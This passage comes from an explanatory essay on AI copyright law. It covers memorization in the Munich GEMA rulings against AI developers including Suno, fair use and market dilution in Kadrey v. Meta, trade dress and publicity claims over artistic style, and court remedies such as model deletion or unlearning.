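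The two results may differ partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could point to lyrics that the model had recited. A language model can memorize a much-repeated chorus, while an image model may retain no particular photograph from an agency's archive. Both findings could therefore be correct under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. Neither supports a general rule that every model contains its training data or that no model does.

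Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", which Getty says does not require an actual copy. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty won on this point, how a developer made a model could matter even if the model contained none of the works, and editing the model afterwards would not change how it was made.

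#### Six songs in Suno

The Munich court extended its reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno. In the full judgment, which circulated in English in August, the judges explain how they inferred what the model contained. GEMA had entered each song's lyrics and title, along with a musical style, without specifying the melody or harmony. It had to repeat the same prompt 176 times to obtain the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", but only four times for the easiest song, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

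The judges compared the music themselves and concluded that the matches were too long and complex to be accidental. They also held that a work can be fixed in a model's probability values, much as in an MP3 file, even though training discards some detail. The Decoder doubts the court's description of the prompts as simple and open-ended, since they contained the complete lyrics. The objection is fair for matching rhythms, because lyrics determine the number of syllables, but less convincing for the melody.

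European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to works that remain in a model's parameters, because keeping a song is not a step in analysing it. The judgment is not final.

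The European Union's highest court may say more about memorization in a case between the publisher Like Company and Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable for infringing responses from Gemini.

If a model itself counts as a copy, suppressing copied material in its outputs is not a sufficient remedy, even when the suppression works, because filters leave the copy in the parameters. Some concept-erasure edits may do so too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the developer's filter.

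An evaluator can use outputs to show that a song is in a model, as GEMA did, but showing that it is absent is harder. If "Atemlos" appears about once in 176 attempts, a test with 50 attempts has a 75% chance of missing it. The evaluator should therefore test the model with its filters off, use many more attempts and report the result as a limit on how easily someone can extract the song.

### Copying during training

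A developer usually has to copy works into a training set before the model can learn from them. Fair use may excuse this copying, depending partly on market harm. The familiar kind of market harm occurs when an output reproduces the original's expression and substitutes for it. Outputs that don't reproduce that expression make this harm less likely, so the illustrator's test provides some evidence for the developer's defence.

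In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Meta's expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but described another kind of harm, market dilution, in which people could use a model trained on novels to flood the market with new ones that copy nobody's text but still reduce human authors' sales. He thought this argument could often defeat fair use, and that Meta won because these authors had presented no meaningful evidence for it.

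Judge William Alsup had taken a different view two days earlier, in a case about Anthropic's use of books. He compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books, and said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Much of the disagreement is about which harm counts. Supporters of the dilution theory rely on the wording of the fair-use law, which refers to the effect of "the use" on the market. The use at issue is the training, so they would count any competition that the training makes possible. Opponents reply that a new romance novel that copies no one's expression is the sort of work copyright is meant to encourage. A judge who accepted the theory would also need evidence of lost sales and a way to separate the effect of copying these books from the general effect of cheap AI writing.

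Law360's *IP Notebook* describes the theory as unsettled. The Copyright Office supported it in 2025, but that support does not bind courts. The Munich judges did not need the theory when they applied American law to Suno's training, because the model had produced recognisable copies. They distinguished the Meta and Anthropic decisions on that ground and rejected fair use.

A developer can lose a copyright case even when its tool's outputs contain none of the copied material. Ross Intelligence copied editorial summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The tool answered questions with judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, rather than Westlaw's summaries. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, though the judges emphasised that this was not a generative AI case.

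The dilution theory would conflict with the illustrator's test, because the lawful woodland scenes that raise a model's retention score could also be evidence of harm to her market. An edit that left the model able to produce her whole genre would score well on retention and do nothing to reduce that harm.

### Claims that can reach a style

An artist who can't show substantial similarity may have a claim under trademark law, which protects buyers from confusion about where goods come from. Trademark law covers names, logos and trade dress (a product's overall appearance).

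In *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha International* (1992), a federal court in New York applied this to painting. Romm Art sold prints by the Israeli artist Itzchak Tarkay, known for his pictures of women in cafés. Simcha sold similar pictures by another artist. The court temporarily stopped Simcha's sales because it thought Tarkay's look was distinctive and buyers were likely to confuse the two artists' work. A test that compared Simcha's pictures with one Tarkay work at a time could easily have missed the similarity, because the protected look ran through a series of pictures.

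*Romm Art* is a weak precedent for artists today. It was an early trial court ruling, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that a product's design qualifies as trade dress only if buyers have come to associate it with a particular source. The illustrator would therefore need evidence, such as a survey, that buyers associate the look of her pictures with her. If trade dress covered every recognisable style, that protection could last indefinitely, whereas copyright expires.

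The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* have made this kind of claim against Midjourney. Midjourney's chief executive had published a list of thousands of artists whose styles the system could imitate. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that the company had imitated their trade dress and falsely suggested that they endorsed its product. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so neither claim is established.

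Publicity rights protect a person's identity from commercial use. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which another singer imitated her voice. Ford had permission to use the song, so Midler's claim concerned her identity and not the music. Sobel notes that the *Andersen* artists also originally pleaded a publicity claim. Judge Orrick dismissed it in 2023 because the artists had not adequately explained how the companies used their names to sell anything.

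These claims depend on names, advertising and what buyers believe, which an evaluator can't judge by comparing two pictures. A new woodland scene could pass the copyright test because it contains none of the illustrator's protected expression, but still carry a forged version of her signature, like the fake signatures ChatGPT added to imitation *New Yorker* cartoons. The evaluator should count signatures and false credits separately, and the developer's lawyers should check how the company advertises the model.

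### What courts can order

A successful copyright claimant in the United States can obtain damages and an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Courts can also order the destruction, or "other reasonable disposition", of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, and a model could count as either. Judges have discretion over this remedy, and "other reasonable disposition" seems broad enough to include editing the model, if the developer can convince the court that the edit works.

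Destroying a general model because of a few pictures would also eliminate a great deal of lawful output. American regulators have ordered companies to delete models in privacy cases. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Unlearning could be a narrower alternative, but Bogen and colleagues advise judges to weigh its technical limits and its effects on unrelated content.

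In other disputes, companies have agreed to delete data or planned to replace models. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to edit or delete its models. When Suno settled with Warner Music in November 2025, it planned to retire its existing models once licensed models were ready to replace them.

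The Munich court's order against Suno comes closer to requiring unlearning. Suno must stop storing the six songs as parameters and stop offering the model in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. None of the orders in PPC Land's detailed list specifies how to check that a song has been removed from the parameters. Suno could comply by withdrawing the model from Germany, but if it edited the model instead, it would need a way to show that the songs were gone.

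The Guangzhou court's order about Ultraman is still the clearest legal test of suppression among these disputes. It applies to outputs, so it doesn't depend on what the parameters contain. But the court did not define an acceptable failure rate or how many prompts to test. The agreement between Concord and Anthropic leaves similar details to later negotiation.
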